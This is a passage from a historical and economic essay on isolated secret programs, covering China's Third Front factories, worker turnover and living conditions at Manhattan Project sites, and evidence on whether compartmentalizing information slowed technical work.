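Many former workers are proud of what they built, including some of the railway workers Meyskens interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Chinese television documentaries go further and present people who went willingly and had no regrets. Kendall, who got to know retirees from the Guizhou electronics plants over five summer visits between 2017 and 2024, mostly through casual conversation, distrusts this picture. He thinks formal recorded interviews encourage people to repeat phrases they have heard in museums and on television.

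The accounts he heard were much flatter. A retiree he calls Old Wang told him that all he needed to know was that life had been hard. When a statue honouring the workers went up in the residential area, Old Wang laughed and said it commemorated only Party members. Another retiree, Old Liu, was asked whether the workers had been satisfied, and said they had been satisfied with having no choice. He remembered that the factory's intellectuals had come willingly, found life there harsh, and used their connections to transfer back to the cities during the reform years. Local recruits like him lacked the educational credentials to follow.

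Yet Old Liu had also written a tribute to the Third Front for a book of essays. People can be proud of something they would have avoided if they could. Most of Kendall's subjects came from the plants that survived and moved to a provincial capital, so workers whose factories went bankrupt may well be more bitter. He also missed the workers who left early for good jobs elsewhere, because they no longer lived in the residential area.

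### What the plants produced

The No. 2 Auto Works had some of the best staff and equipment in the country, but Naughton writes that it "actually produced very few trucks" at its mountain site. He gives no production figures, and the remark probably fits the plant's early years better than the 1980s. Spreading the factory over several valleys can't have helped. He judges that many Third Front plants made nothing and many others assembled tiny batches more or less by hand.

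The electronics complex in Guizhou, known as Base 083, is the closer comparison for high-technology work. The ministry that ran it controlled nearly all of China's scarce electronics expertise and put part of it into about twenty factories in the valleys around the small cities of Kaili and Duyun. Most of these factories took three or four years to start operating. The semiconductor plant that the Beijing Tube Factory helped set up received its first recruits in 1966 and was running by 1970. Some of the plants made products that people wanted to buy, and newspapers in the 1980s praised those of a Base 083 factory in Kaili, usually without mentioning the Third Front.

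A 1984 report by the State Council, China's cabinet, judged only 48 per cent of the program's projects worth developing further, and the state abandoned the other 52 per cent. These figures count projects rather than money or people. Officials also made the judgement when China no longer expected an invasion and wanted factories that could sell to consumers. Even so, the failure rate was very high for a program that had absorbed so many of the country's best workers.

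Meyskens objects that the Third Front was meant as insurance against a war, not to maximise economic output. China's leaders had reason to fear a war, although none came. But most of the main railway lines were not ready when the danger was greatest. Construction teams finished only one before 1970, and more than half were not running until after 1973, by which time relations with the United States had already improved. Meyskens concedes that the lines would have been of limited use in a war before the mid-1970s. Naughton thinks the factories never provided any concrete military benefit.

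### Leaving the mountains

After 1979, economic policy favoured the coast again, and the state no longer had a good reason to keep highly skilled people inland. It let many of them move with their teams intact. The No. 2 Auto Works eventually moved to Wuhan, a major city, and then formed joint ventures with foreign carmakers. The careers of its former staff suggest how much talent had been in those valleys. Li Lanqing, who worked there for several years, later became executive vice-premier. Chen Qingtai turned the company into one of China's first conglomerates and then helped to shape the reform of other state firms.

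Some of Base 083's factories first opened small outposts, called "windows", in Shenzhen, the new special economic zone next to Hong Kong. In the early 1990s the headquarters and six of the factories moved to the suburbs of Guiyang, Guizhou's capital, under the new name Zhenhua, and the company shifted substantial operations to Shenzhen. Most of the plants that stayed behind went bankrupt. By the early 2010s only one Third Front factory was still operating in Kaili. Zhenhua still makes military electronics, so the expertise stayed in the defence industry after the isolation ended.

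Between 1979 and 1982 the army also sent 20,000 of its engineering troops to Shenzhen, often at very short notice. The army had originally set up their corps to build the Third Front. Naughton notes that only a minority of them reached the middle class or above in the booming city. Political credentials from the Mao years strongly influenced who did.

Naughton credits China with protecting "clusters of expertise" that a sudden market reform would have scattered. China moved some of its best groups to places where they could earn a living, and its fast-growing economy could absorb them. Most specialists in the Russian nuclear cities stayed where they were when the funding stopped. It seems that a state can later recover much of the value of an isolated workforce, though not the years already spent in isolation, if it lets people move together.

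Some workers left without waiting for their factories to move. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Base 083 plants suffered both shrinking orders and a "brain drain". The educated staff the program had worked hard to bring in were the most able to leave, so the remaining workforce became more local and less qualified.

### Why a wasteful program could still help the places it reached

Naughton has held for decades that the program was a mistake. In *The Third Front* (1988), he judged its harm to China's development "certainly more far-reaching than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution". In *Industrialization from scratch* (2021), the economists Fan and Zou found lasting benefits for the districts that received the plants, a separate question from the program's effect on China as a whole.

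Fan and Zou studied whether a temporary burst of factory building leaves a local economy better off decades later. As with the Soviet science cities, the choice of sites could distort the comparison, but the Third Front planners' criteria were well documented. For defence, they wanted rugged ground close to an existing railway. Fan and Zou accounted for both features when comparing places. They also used the date the railway arrived, because planners in a hurry invested little in districts that were connected slightly too late, even though their economies had looked similar to those of districts connected in time.

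A 2017 version of the paper reports that where Third Front plants had employed an extra one per cent of local workers in 1985, private manufacturing employed an extra 2.1 per cent in 2004. That difference equals about 80 per cent of the average share. Private firms there were also about 10 per cent more productive, and manufacturing wages were about 3 per cent higher. The published article attributes the long-run gains to new private firms, which suggests that the old plants left behind useful skills and suppliers.

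But the same investment would have produced more elsewhere. Suppose a factory would make 100 units of output a year on the coast or 60 in the mountains, and would lead neighbouring firms to make another 20 in either place. Building it in the mountains gives the district 80 more units, but the country gets 80 instead of 120. Moving the factory inland could raise national output only if the benefit to neighbouring firms were much greater in poor districts, and Fan and Zou found that it was about the same everywhere. They conclude that the program reduced regional inequality but probably made the economy less efficient.

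The gains went mostly to local people rather than to the workers who had been moved. The 2017 version finds no effect on migration into these districts, and the new factory workers came largely from the surrounding countryside. An engineer from Shanghai might have spent fifteen years in a valley where farmers' children later got better jobs as a result.

### Remoteness or the Cultural Revolution?

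Isolation can't be blamed for all the poor results, because the Cultural Revolution began less than two years after the Third Front did and halted the first wave of construction in late 1966. Kendall cites both political upheaval and mountainous terrain as reasons the Guizhou electronics plants took so long to start. The Cultural Revolution also disrupted factories in Beijing and other cities, so some of the damage would have happened wherever the workers had been.

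Rushed construction caused separate harm. Planners expected war, and their haste led to shoddy building and years of repairs. On the railway from Chengdu to Kunming, 2,100 workers died, many parts had to be rebuilt because of design errors, and engineers later abandoned about a quarter of the original route.

Other problems came from the sites themselves. Planners put one bearing factory in Gansu province 80 kilometres from the nearest city. The local water turned out to be contaminated, and lorries were still bringing in drinking water years later. Managers also had to build roads and welfare facilities that an urban factory could have shared. These costs continued after the Cultural Revolution ended in 1976, and they help explain why so many enterprises moved out over the next two decades. The reforms of the 1980s were another reason, because military orders fell and firms had to find customers.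 Distance would have been less of a problem for a laboratory with a guaranteed budget and nothing to sell than it was for a truck factory.

No similar set of factories escaped the political turmoil, so nobody can say exactly how much politics and isolation each contributed. Politics probably contributed a good deal to the slow starts of the late 1960s. Isolation more plausibly caused the workers' wish to go home and the later exodus of educated staff, since both lasted long after the political campaigns stopped.

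### The nuclear weapons laboratory

China's nuclear weapons laboratory is a closer parallel to a secret research team than any of these factories. It was set up in the late 1950s, before the Third Front began, on a high grassland in Qinghai, in the northwest. Around the end of the 1960s it began moving to Sichuan, as the state shifted strategic work further out of reach of a Soviet attack. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, during the Cultural Revolution. A remote site and national turmoil evidently did not prevent this small, high-priority program from succeeding.

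The laboratory had advantages that a Third Front factory lacked. It needed to make only a few devices, and it had priority access to the country's scientists and supplies. Some of its work was also less isolated, because many of its theorists were based in Beijing in those years. The dates of the tests are therefore weak evidence of how productive a team would be if everyone on it had to live and work at a remote site.

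The official record of the move inland was sparse even two decades later. According to a nuclear ministry history cited in Naughton's 1988 article, construction of a "rear base" for the industry began in 1966 and production started around 1970. Naughton guessed that the base was in western Hunan or southwestern Hubei, but could not confirm the location.

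## Why did so many workers leave the Manhattan Project's secret sites?

Most workers on the Manhattan Project were free to resign, so they are better evidence of how people react to an isolated site than Soviet or Chinese workers who had to stay. Huge numbers resigned from the two main production sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Employment on the project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. The Manhattan District, the army organisation that ran the project, compiled a secret history of its efforts to recruit and keep workers. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a graph from that history to estimate that contractors had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, nearly five for each job at the peak. By then more than 560,000 people had left.

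These totals include the period after the war ended. Wellerstein puts the number of hires up to August 1945 at about 485,000. The totals may also count some people more than once, because workers moved between war jobs and sometimes came back.

### Turnover at Oak Ridge and Hanford

The District's history gives the three-month average turnover for three groups of workers. The third group worked for Tennessee Eastman, a contractor that ran one of the Oak Ridge plants.

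| | Hanford construction, April–June 1944 | Oak Ridge construction, February–April 1944 | Oak Ridge operations, January–March 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly turnover | 20% | 17% | 6.6% |
| Resignations per dismissal | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| **Share of resignations by reason** | | | |
| Worker's own illness | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Moving elsewhere | 19% | 25% | 31% |
| Another job | 14% | 10% | 8% |
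| Working conditions | 13% | 14% | 21% |
| Illness in the family | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Living conditions | 7% | 12% | 7% |
| Military service | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Wages | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| School | – | – | 2% |

A crew of 10,000 that loses 20 per cent of its members a month needs 2,000 replacements a month, or 24,000 a year, to stay the same size. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about 7 per cent of the original crew would remain after twelve months, compared with about 44 per cent at a monthly loss of 6.6 per cent. Newcomers probably left more readily than people who had settled in, so even Hanford could have kept an experienced core. Its construction force peaked at nearly 44,000, when a 20 per cent monthly rate would have meant almost 300 departures a day. *Christmas at Hanford* (Distillations, 2008) also puts losses from the camp at hundreds of workers a day.

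Hanford used about a hundred travelling recruiters to replace the workers who left. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Phil Gardner’s Interview*, Gardner, who ran the site's recruiting in seven states, recalls getting telegrams that listed the week's openings, including one that asked for 600 labourers and 200 carpenters. In eleven months his recruiters sent more than 15,000 people from four states where an official had told him that nobody was left to hire. They had no time to check skills, so they took a man's word that he was a carpenter. They also could not give medical examinations on the road, which Gardner thought explained many of the site's rejections of new arrivals. High turnover could therefore cause more turnover, because the rush to fill vacancies brought in people unsuited to the work. Hanford could keep hiring this way because the government gave it priority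 over other war industries for workers.

Workers left even though the sites tried to stop them. From August 1943, the sites interviewed anyone who wanted to resign and tried to change their mind. An employer could also refuse a departing worker the certificate needed to take another job, which in principle kept that worker unemployed for sixty days.

Extra pay seems to have been more effective at keeping workers. In August 1943 DuPont, the company that built and ran Hanford, cut the working week from 58 hours to 48 against General Groves's advice, and turnover among electricians and steamfitters rose sharply. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week. Turnover fell and recruitment improved, apparently because people wanted the extra pay. Yet only 2 per cent of those who resigned from Hanford construction the following spring gave wages as their reason. The longer week may have solved the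 problem by then, or the recorded reasons may be a poor guide to what people wanted.

The list of reasons does not include isolation. Some workers who left because of it were probably counted under "moving elsewhere", which included going home and joining a husband. Half the women who resigned from Tennessee Eastman gave "moving elsewhere" as their reason, compared with 17 per cent of the men. The sixty-day rule also gave people a motive to claim illness instead of admitting that they disliked the place. But much of the illness must have been real, since dust caused a quarter of the cases at Hanford.

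Hanford was a hard place to live. Workers did ten-hour days and slept in spartan barracks separated by race and sex, and even some married couples had to live apart. A commenter on Wellerstein's article quotes Robert Bubenzer, a production supervisor, who told an interviewer in 1986 that it was "almost like being in prison" and that drunkenness, depression and loneliness were common.

DuPont tried to make up for this with a cinema, a bowling alley, beer halls and sports. To hold down turnover, it also put on Christmas carnivals in 1943 and 1944, with variety shows and circus acts for white workers and mostly cards and bingo for Black workers. According to the District's history, experienced construction workers found the two production sites better than average, while people from cities missed the "bright lights".

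### How much of the turnover came from isolation?

Much of the turnover would have happened even if the sites had not been secret. Construction workers were used to finishing a job and moving on within a few months, whereas these jobs lasted years. Some departures were planned. For instance, when the project ran short of electricians, it borrowed about 2,500 from other employers for ninety days each. Wartime labour was also so scarce that anyone who disliked a job could usually find another.

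The obvious way to estimate how much extra turnover isolation caused would be to compare Hanford with an ordinary shipyard or aircraft plant. The District's history doesn't allow that comparison, because it says only that turnover was above the peacetime normal, "as on most war projects", and gives no figures for the other projects.

Construction crews and plant operators worked at the same secret site, Oak Ridge, but the crews lost 17 per cent of their members a month and the operators 6.6 per cent. The figures are almost a year apart, and housing may have improved in between. Even so, such a large gap suggests that the type of work mattered a great deal. Operating a plant is closer to long-term technical work than construction is, so the lower figure is the better guide to an isolated technical program. According to the history, however, isolation affected the operators more than any other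 workers, because they were used to living in larger cities.

Secrecy probably made all of this worse. The District used posters and contests to appeal to workers' patriotism, but it could not tell them why their particular jobs mattered.

### Why did the scientists at Los Alamos stay?

Los Alamos had stricter controls than the production sites, yet most of its scientists seem to have stayed until the war was won. The evidence is indirect, because there seems to be no turnover rate to compare with Hanford's. *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project* (Truslow and Smith, 1961) lists the eight men who led the technical divisions shortly before the war ended, and the first to leave went in November 1945. Two senior administrators, E. U. Condon and W. R. Dennes, left within months of the laboratory's opening in 1943, but neither had definitely decided to stay.

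Until the autumn of 1944, Los Alamos staff could not travel outside a small local area or meet acquaintances from outside the project, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. They could not receive visitors, and their families could not live in any town within 40 miles, according to the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History, Nonscientific Aspects of Los Alamos Project Y* (1973). They posted their letters unsealed for a censor, who read them, sealed the ones he approved and sent the rest back.

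Official censorship at Los Alamos began after staff suspected in 1943 that someone was secretly opening their mail. Groves investigated and found that nobody was, but many of the staff then urged him to introduce censorship. Hawkins (1961), who describes this in the war-years volume of *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project*, also writes that most people accepted the travel limits and that a few thought them too lax. Hawkins was the laboratory's security agent, so he may have been inclined to remember the rules as acceptable. But he admits that the end of the travel limits came as a general relief after "a year and a half of extreme restriction".

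The scientists probably put up with all this partly because they knew what they were building and thought the war might depend on it. But the first enlisted men sent to Los Alamos had volunteered to serve overseas, and they resented guarding a laboratory whose purpose nobody would explain to them. Their morale changed when they learned that Los Alamos had produced the Hiroshima bomb. This suggests that knowing the purpose mattered, although the soldiers had other grievances, including worse quarters and slow promotion.

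The scientists also had remarkable colleagues, including the physicist Niels Bohr, who visited as a consultant. Hawkins credits him with raising morale and improving cooperation with the army. Any member of the scientific staff could hear how the whole project was going at a weekly colloquium, and Hawkins thought this helped maintain a sense of common effort.

Some workers found the isolation hard even with good colleagues. The Special Engineer Detachment was a unit of soldiers with technical training who worked in the laboratory alongside the civilians. Unlike the civilians, they could not bring their wives and children, because there was no housing for married enlisted men. Security rules also barred their wives from nearby towns. Hawkins judged that the restrictions on travel and outside contact were a "very much greater hardship" for these men than for civilians, so having families on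 site probably made a large difference.

### The burden on families

Providing for families took up much of the scientists' time. The laboratory needed a school, a nursery and a hospital, and it never had enough housing. In its first eight months, the governing board, which included some of the leading scientists, spent perhaps two-thirds of its time on non-technical matters such as housing, transport and pay. In May 1943 the board itself was allocating the last six apartments. Hawkins writes that the housing shortage made it harder to recruit and keep staff throughout the war.

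Wives bore much of the strain. Scientists knew the nature of the work before they came but had instructions to tell their families nothing, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Life at Los Alamos*. The White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Life at Los Alamos* (2020) describes psychological effects on many residents, especially scientists' wives. Ruth Marshak, a physicist's wife who taught at the school and worked in the housing office, called the fence "a symbol of our isolated lives".

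At Los Alamos, managers strongly encouraged wives to take jobs, and the project bused in about 60 Native American maids a day so that the wives could work. Births also overwhelmed the medical facilities, according to CNM's *The History of New Mexico*. Claire Ulam Weiner, who was a child there, remembered men whispering in corners at parties and grew up thinking all fathers did this.

### Were they free to leave?

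Some of the people who stayed had little choice. Soldiers could not resign, and the army's Special Engineer Detachment had grown to 1,823 men by October 1945. Civilian scientists could resign, but most were young enough to be drafted and the laboratory had to arrange for them to be excused, so a man who left risked the draft. From February 1944 the War Department refused to excuse its contractors' employees under 22. The army drafted the laboratory's youngest scientists and sent them back to the same work in uniform.

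High pay does not seem to have kept the scientists there, and if anything, pay was a reason to leave. University recruits earned roughly their old salaries, adjusted for a twelve-month year. A dispute with the army over pay policy blocked promotions for the laboratory's first year. Technicians without degrees often earned more than the younger scientists above them.

### When the war ended

Most administrative and technical employees came to Los Alamos without knowing how long they would stay, and nobody could promise the staff a date for going home. But many of the academics were on leave from universities, and most people could expect to go when the war ended. Technical work almost stopped after Japan surrendered. Norris Bradbury, who became director in October 1945, expected the staff to shrink to about a third of its wartime size. His forecast was partly based on the departure of soldiers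 who had lived in barracks and the lack of houses for civilians to replace them, so it doesn't show how many scientists wanted to quit.

By this time isolation was easing. The travel limits had ended a year earlier and censorship stopped soon after the war, so tighter controls can't explain the exodus. The loss of a shared purpose probably explains part of it. Truslow and Smith describe technicians and clerks in poor housing who were anxious to leave after the "removal of patriotic pressure". The end of the war also brought good job offers from universities and companies, which the laboratory struggled to match because it was still under wartime pay controls. Then in the winter of 1945–46 the town ran short of water, which finally persuaded many residents who already resented the way the army ran the community to leave.

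Some scientists stayed despite better-paid offers elsewhere. Truslow and Smith attribute this to interesting work, a belief that the country needed it, loyalty to the laboratory and the beauty of the surrounding landscape. Others put off deciding, which made it hard for the laboratory to plan. In May 1946 the laboratory announced that from September it would no longer pay for departing staff to travel home, and most of the undecided then made up their minds.

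## Does compartmentalization slow technical work?

General Groves let the scientists at Los Alamos know they were building a bomb but deliberately kept this from most of the workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford. He and some of the project's physicists disagreed for years about whether compartmentalization had helped or delayed the project. The evidence suggests that the delay depends on the type of work, and can be small in routine production and large in research whose parts affect one another.

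### What a barrier between teams does

Suppose a secret program has ten teams. If every team can talk directly to every other, there are 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 possible links. If the program requires teams to communicate only through one security office, ten links remain, one for each team. With twenty teams, the same rule would reduce the number of links from 190 to 20.

This limits what a spy in any one team can give away, although a spy in the central office could give away almost everything. The rule may also save time. If every pair of teams met for an hour a week, each team would spend nine hours a week in meetings, many of them useless.

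But nobody knows in advance which of the 45 conversations will matter. A mistake that one team can't see may be obvious to another, but the office will put the two in touch only if somebody there understands both teams' work well enough to notice. Teams may also struggle with problems that someone elsewhere could solve quickly. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk published in 1976, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled a trip to Chicago, before Los Alamos opened, to ask each research group there about its problems. One group had spent three months on a problem, and solved it within half an hour after Feynman suggested a different approach.

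Knowing what a task is for also gives people a reason to hurry and helps them judge which errors matter and which shortcuts are safe. Written instructions can replace some of that knowledge, but they cover only the situations their author anticipated.

### Groves and Szilard

Groves believed compartmentalization made the project faster as well as safer. In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he argued that people who knew only what their jobs required would stick to those jobs. The project existed to make a weapon, and he didn't want scientists using it to satisfy their curiosity.

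He had some grounds for this worry. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller led the theoretical work on implosion, a design that used conventional explosives to compress the bomb's core. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021), a history of the laboratory's computing, reports that Teller neglected this work because he was absorbed in the idea of a hydrogen bomb, and that his superior replaced him in July 1944.

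The historian Stanley Goldberg became Groves's main defender. Earlier histories had celebrated the physicists, but Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, argued that Groves understood, as they did not, that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many components the project needed. Goldberg had at first shared the common view of Groves as a bumbling officer obsessed with procedure. He came to think that Groves "was a genius at putting large organizations together", as he told Isenstein (1995) in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, a Library of Congress profile. On this view, Groves divided an enormous job into manageable pieces and reassembled them, and the country had a bomb in under three years.

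That record shows that a heavily compartmentalized project can succeed, but not that compartmentalization helped. Groves also had extraordinary access to people and materials. On his first day, he got the project the highest priority rating by threatening to tell the president that the official responsible did not consider it the most important project of the war.

Groves gave people a way around the compartments. He testified in 1954 that anyone who thought something would delay the bomb by even a day had a duty to telephone him directly. But the rule could help only if the caller understood enough of the project to recognise a delay.

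The best-known criticism of compartmentalization came from Leo Szilard, a physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction years before anyone discovered fission. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that compartmentalization had delayed the atomic bomb by eighteen months. His main example was the conclusion that the United States could produce enough uranium-235 to make bombs. He said Americans might have reached it in the autumn of 1940 if they had been free to combine what they knew. British scientists, who could talk to one another, reached it first and informed Washington in the middle of 1941. Szilard thought the United States could have had a bomb by the spring of 1944 without the delay.

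Szilard objected to barriers to sharing information among people who already knew the secret, not to secrecy towards outsiders. He had urged British physicists to adopt the latter in the 1930s, and they found the idea entirely alien (Physics Today, 1976).

His figure of eighteen months is hard to accept, because his main example runs from the autumn of 1940 to the middle of 1941, about nine months, and so explains only half the delay. He also complained that Americans could not discuss plutonium production with Canadian colleagues, who went on to develop a better process, but he did not estimate how much time this lost. His main example also predates Groves, who took charge in September 1942, so it concerns rules that an earlier government committee had adopted.

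Lewis gives Szilard some indirect support. Americans had done little or no research on how neutrons spread through a bomb until the British shared their findings in 1941. But until the end of that year, the American program had concentrated on how to produce material for a bomb, since a weapon design was useless without it. Freer discussion might or might not have changed that priority.

Neither Szilard nor Groves was a neutral witness. In July 1945, while Szilard was circulating a petition about the use of the bomb, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence against Szilard, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*.

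### Oppenheimer's colloquium

At Los Alamos, by contrast, scientists could talk fairly freely with each other, though controls kept information from leaving the site. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium for the whole scientific staff, and Groves tolerated it.

This kind of openness could bring help from unlikely people. In October 1943 the theorists were struggling to calculate how much uranium a bomb would need, and their leader took the problem to the laboratory's governing board. One member, Dana Mitchell, was in charge of procurement. He had bought equipment for the physics department at Columbia University, where an astronomer used IBM punched-card machines to calculate orbits. Mitchell suggested trying the same machines, which he thought could shorten a calculation from many months to a few weeks. A security office deciding who needed to know about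 neutron calculations would probably not have included him.

The arrangement weakened security. Klaus Fuchs, one of the two Los Alamos spies described earlier, belonged to the scientific staff, so he could learn far more than one team's share of the work.

### What the staff at Oak Ridge did not know

Some thirty years after the events, Feynman told a story about a site with much stricter compartments. It is one participant's recollection, and he enjoyed a good anecdote, so he may have embellished it.

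The staff at Oak Ridge were learning to separate uranium-235. Los Alamos sent them instructions for measuring how much of it their samples contained, but they kept getting the measurements wrong. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on visiting to see what they were doing. The army objected because it wanted to keep information about Los Alamos in one place, but he went anyway. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way, and when they said yes, he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

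Army officers had considered the danger. They knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required, about 20 kilograms in Feynman's telling, and concluded that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. They did not know that this figure didn't apply to a tank of liquid. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so perhaps a hundredth as much could become critical in water, meaning that it would sustain a chain reaction and give off enough radiation to kill people nearby.

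Two groups at Los Alamos worked out how much material the Oak Ridge plant could safely keep together. Robert Christy's group studied solutions, and Feynman's studied dry powder in boxes. Christy caught pneumonia, so Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but missed others on the other side of the wall. The simple remedies were to space the boxes out and add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons.

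A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the Oak Ridge staff what to do without explaining why. Feynman replied that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them. Using a line Oppenheimer had given him, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how it all worked. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations, and their engineers began to redesign the plant.

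When Feynman returned a few months later to check the new design, he could not read the blueprints. He pointed to a symbol and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, mainly to find out whether it was a valve. The engineers traced the pipes and realized he had found a real flaw.

Feynman believed that the plant would have blown up if nobody had paid attention to the problem. That is hard to check, because Oak Ridge was producing only tiny amounts of uranium-235 at the time and somebody might have noticed the danger later. But the boxes behind the wall support his argument to the colonel. A rule limiting the number of boxes in one room would not have covered them, whereas someone who knew that neutrons pass through walls could have recognized the danger.

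### The computing group that learned its purpose

The other case concerns the IBM machines that Mitchell had suggested. By the time they arrived in April 1944, the laboratory needed them to model implosion. Most of the operators were soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, who fed cards through the machines without knowing what the numbers meant.

In Feynman's account, the group had finished only three problems in nine months when he took it over. He thought the trouble was that nobody had told the soldiers anything. Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers, and Feynman gave a lecture explaining what the calculations were for. The soldiers were thrilled to learn that they were helping to fight the war. They began working at night without supervision and inventing better methods, and they completed nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate.

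Other records suggest a smaller jump. Lewis counts eight implosion problems finished by the end of 1944, or nearly one a month. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, dates the lecture to about March 1945 and counts twelve problems in the following four months, or three a month. These figures imply that the group worked a little over three times as fast after the lecture as it had in 1944.

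Several other things had changed too. Faster multiplying machines, two of which could also divide, had come into use in November 1944. In January 1945 the laboratory moved Stanley Frankel, who had been running the operation, to other work. He had become so fascinated by the machines that he was using one to print tables of arctangents, which the laboratory already had. The group had also begun to run up to three problems at once, with a different colour of card for each, so that machines no longer sat idle. Running several problems at once could by itself account for most of a threefold increase.

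Even so, the lecture may account for much of the improvement, because Lewis says the soldiers themselves came up with the coloured cards after they learned the purpose of their work. Nobody can separate the effects, because there was only one group and no comparison.

The group's work just before the first bomb test is more persuasive, because the soldiers' method depended on understanding the calculation. Christy needed results for the final design within about a month. Feynman at first said this was impossible, but he cleared the machines of all other work and put the challenge to the group. Operators normally corrected an error by going back and repeating the work from that point. While Feynman was away for three days after his wife died, the soldiers noticed that an error on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle and spread slowly from there. So they ran a small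 deck of about ten cards around the error, which went through the machines faster than the full deck of fifty. They used it to correct the full deck while the full deck kept running, and they finished in time.

### Can anyone measure the cost?

Two economic studies measured what happened when governments or wars cut inventors and scientists off from each other's results. They cover many more cases than stories from one laboratory, which can't show how much restricting knowledge hinders work on average. Neither study examined barriers between teams in a single program.

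During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25. They could not disclose their inventions or obtain patents, and they risked prison if they disobeyed. On 30 November 1945, the office lifted almost all the orders at once. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this mass release to compare long periods of secrecy with short ones.

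Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so Gross couldn't simply compare secret patents with the rest. But an application from 1940 might have spent five years under a secrecy order, and one from 1945 only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others from the same year and field, then checked whether the gap in later citations varied with the application date. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

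For inventors outside the government's wartime research program, longer secrecy meant less follow-on work. Relative to similar patents, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which had been secret for longer. By one estimate, they received about 1.65 times as many citations. The difference came mainly from inventions made three or four years afterwards, and it then faded. Firms also changed direction. After allowing for patenting before the war, a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a firm with hardly any secret applications.

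Gross found no detectable loss of citations for contractors in the wartime research program. These firms had a government customer and could ask permission to share a secret invention with people who needed it, especially military suppliers. This suggests that secrecy may do less harm when it includes a working procedure for exceptions. A state program would resemble these contractors more than the other groups.

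The results for the other firms probably overstate the harm from lost knowledge, because the orders also stopped them from profiting from their inventions. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because patent examiners added most of them and the record begins only in 1947. As far as Gross could tell, the orders did protect the secrets, since new technical terms from secret patents hardly spread to other patents or to books until 1945.

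*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines a much larger break in scientific contact. When the First World War began in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with those in Germany and its partners. Journals arrived late, organisers cancelled conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. The economists collected papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. The share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations of work from home. Scientists still cited enemy research from before the war at about the expected rate, so they probably failed to cite the newer work because they had not seen it, rather than because they refused to.

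The economists measured the effect on output by comparing fields that had relied on the other side's best work with fields that had relied on research at home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on foreign research, while American biologists had not. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers in these journals fell by about 30 per cent compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the enemy camp also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations. The loss was at least twice as large for those who had depended on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had depended on the top 3 or 5 per cent. The most productive scientists lost far more output than the rest.

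Most of the other obvious ways the war could have damaged science do not explain the pattern. The result held when Iaria and colleagues excluded chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons, and when they controlled for events that affected a whole field within one camp in a given year. Scientists who had relied on foreign research were no more likely to die than other scientists.

These scientists could still talk to everyone on their own side, so they were more like a whole laboratory cut off from the outside world than a single team isolated within one. Isolating a single team might harm its work less, because managers can pass on the results they know it needs, or more, because the missing results come from people working on the same device.

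### Which work suffers most?

Compartments do least harm when someone who understands the whole job can specify each part in advance and the parts then stay the same. For example, in March 1944, while Los Alamos was waiting for its IBM machines, physicists tested the implosion calculation on a group of people, mostly women, who used desk calculators. One person only multiplied, another only added, and each passed her result to the next on an index card. The group worked as fast as the physicists expected the machines to, and much faster than when each person did every step herself.

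Nobody officially told this group the purpose of its work, even after the soldiers downstairs had heard Feynman's lecture. This seems to have done little harm, because a supervisor with a degree in mathematics wrote out the steps for each problem. But checking took a lot of work, because the group did its more important calculations twice to catch mistakes. The soldiers who understood their problem found a way to repair an error without repeating everything.

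Much production work is similar. A young chemist at Oak Ridge had to call uranium "Tuballoy" and faced prison if he used its real name, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*. He still worked there through the war and for many years afterward. Narrow tasks are also easier to teach to replacements, which must have helped at sites that lost so many workers every month. But production can be divided into separate tasks only once people understand the process. Oak Ridge was a factory, but its compartments were still dangerous because the process was new and depended on physics its staff had never heard of.

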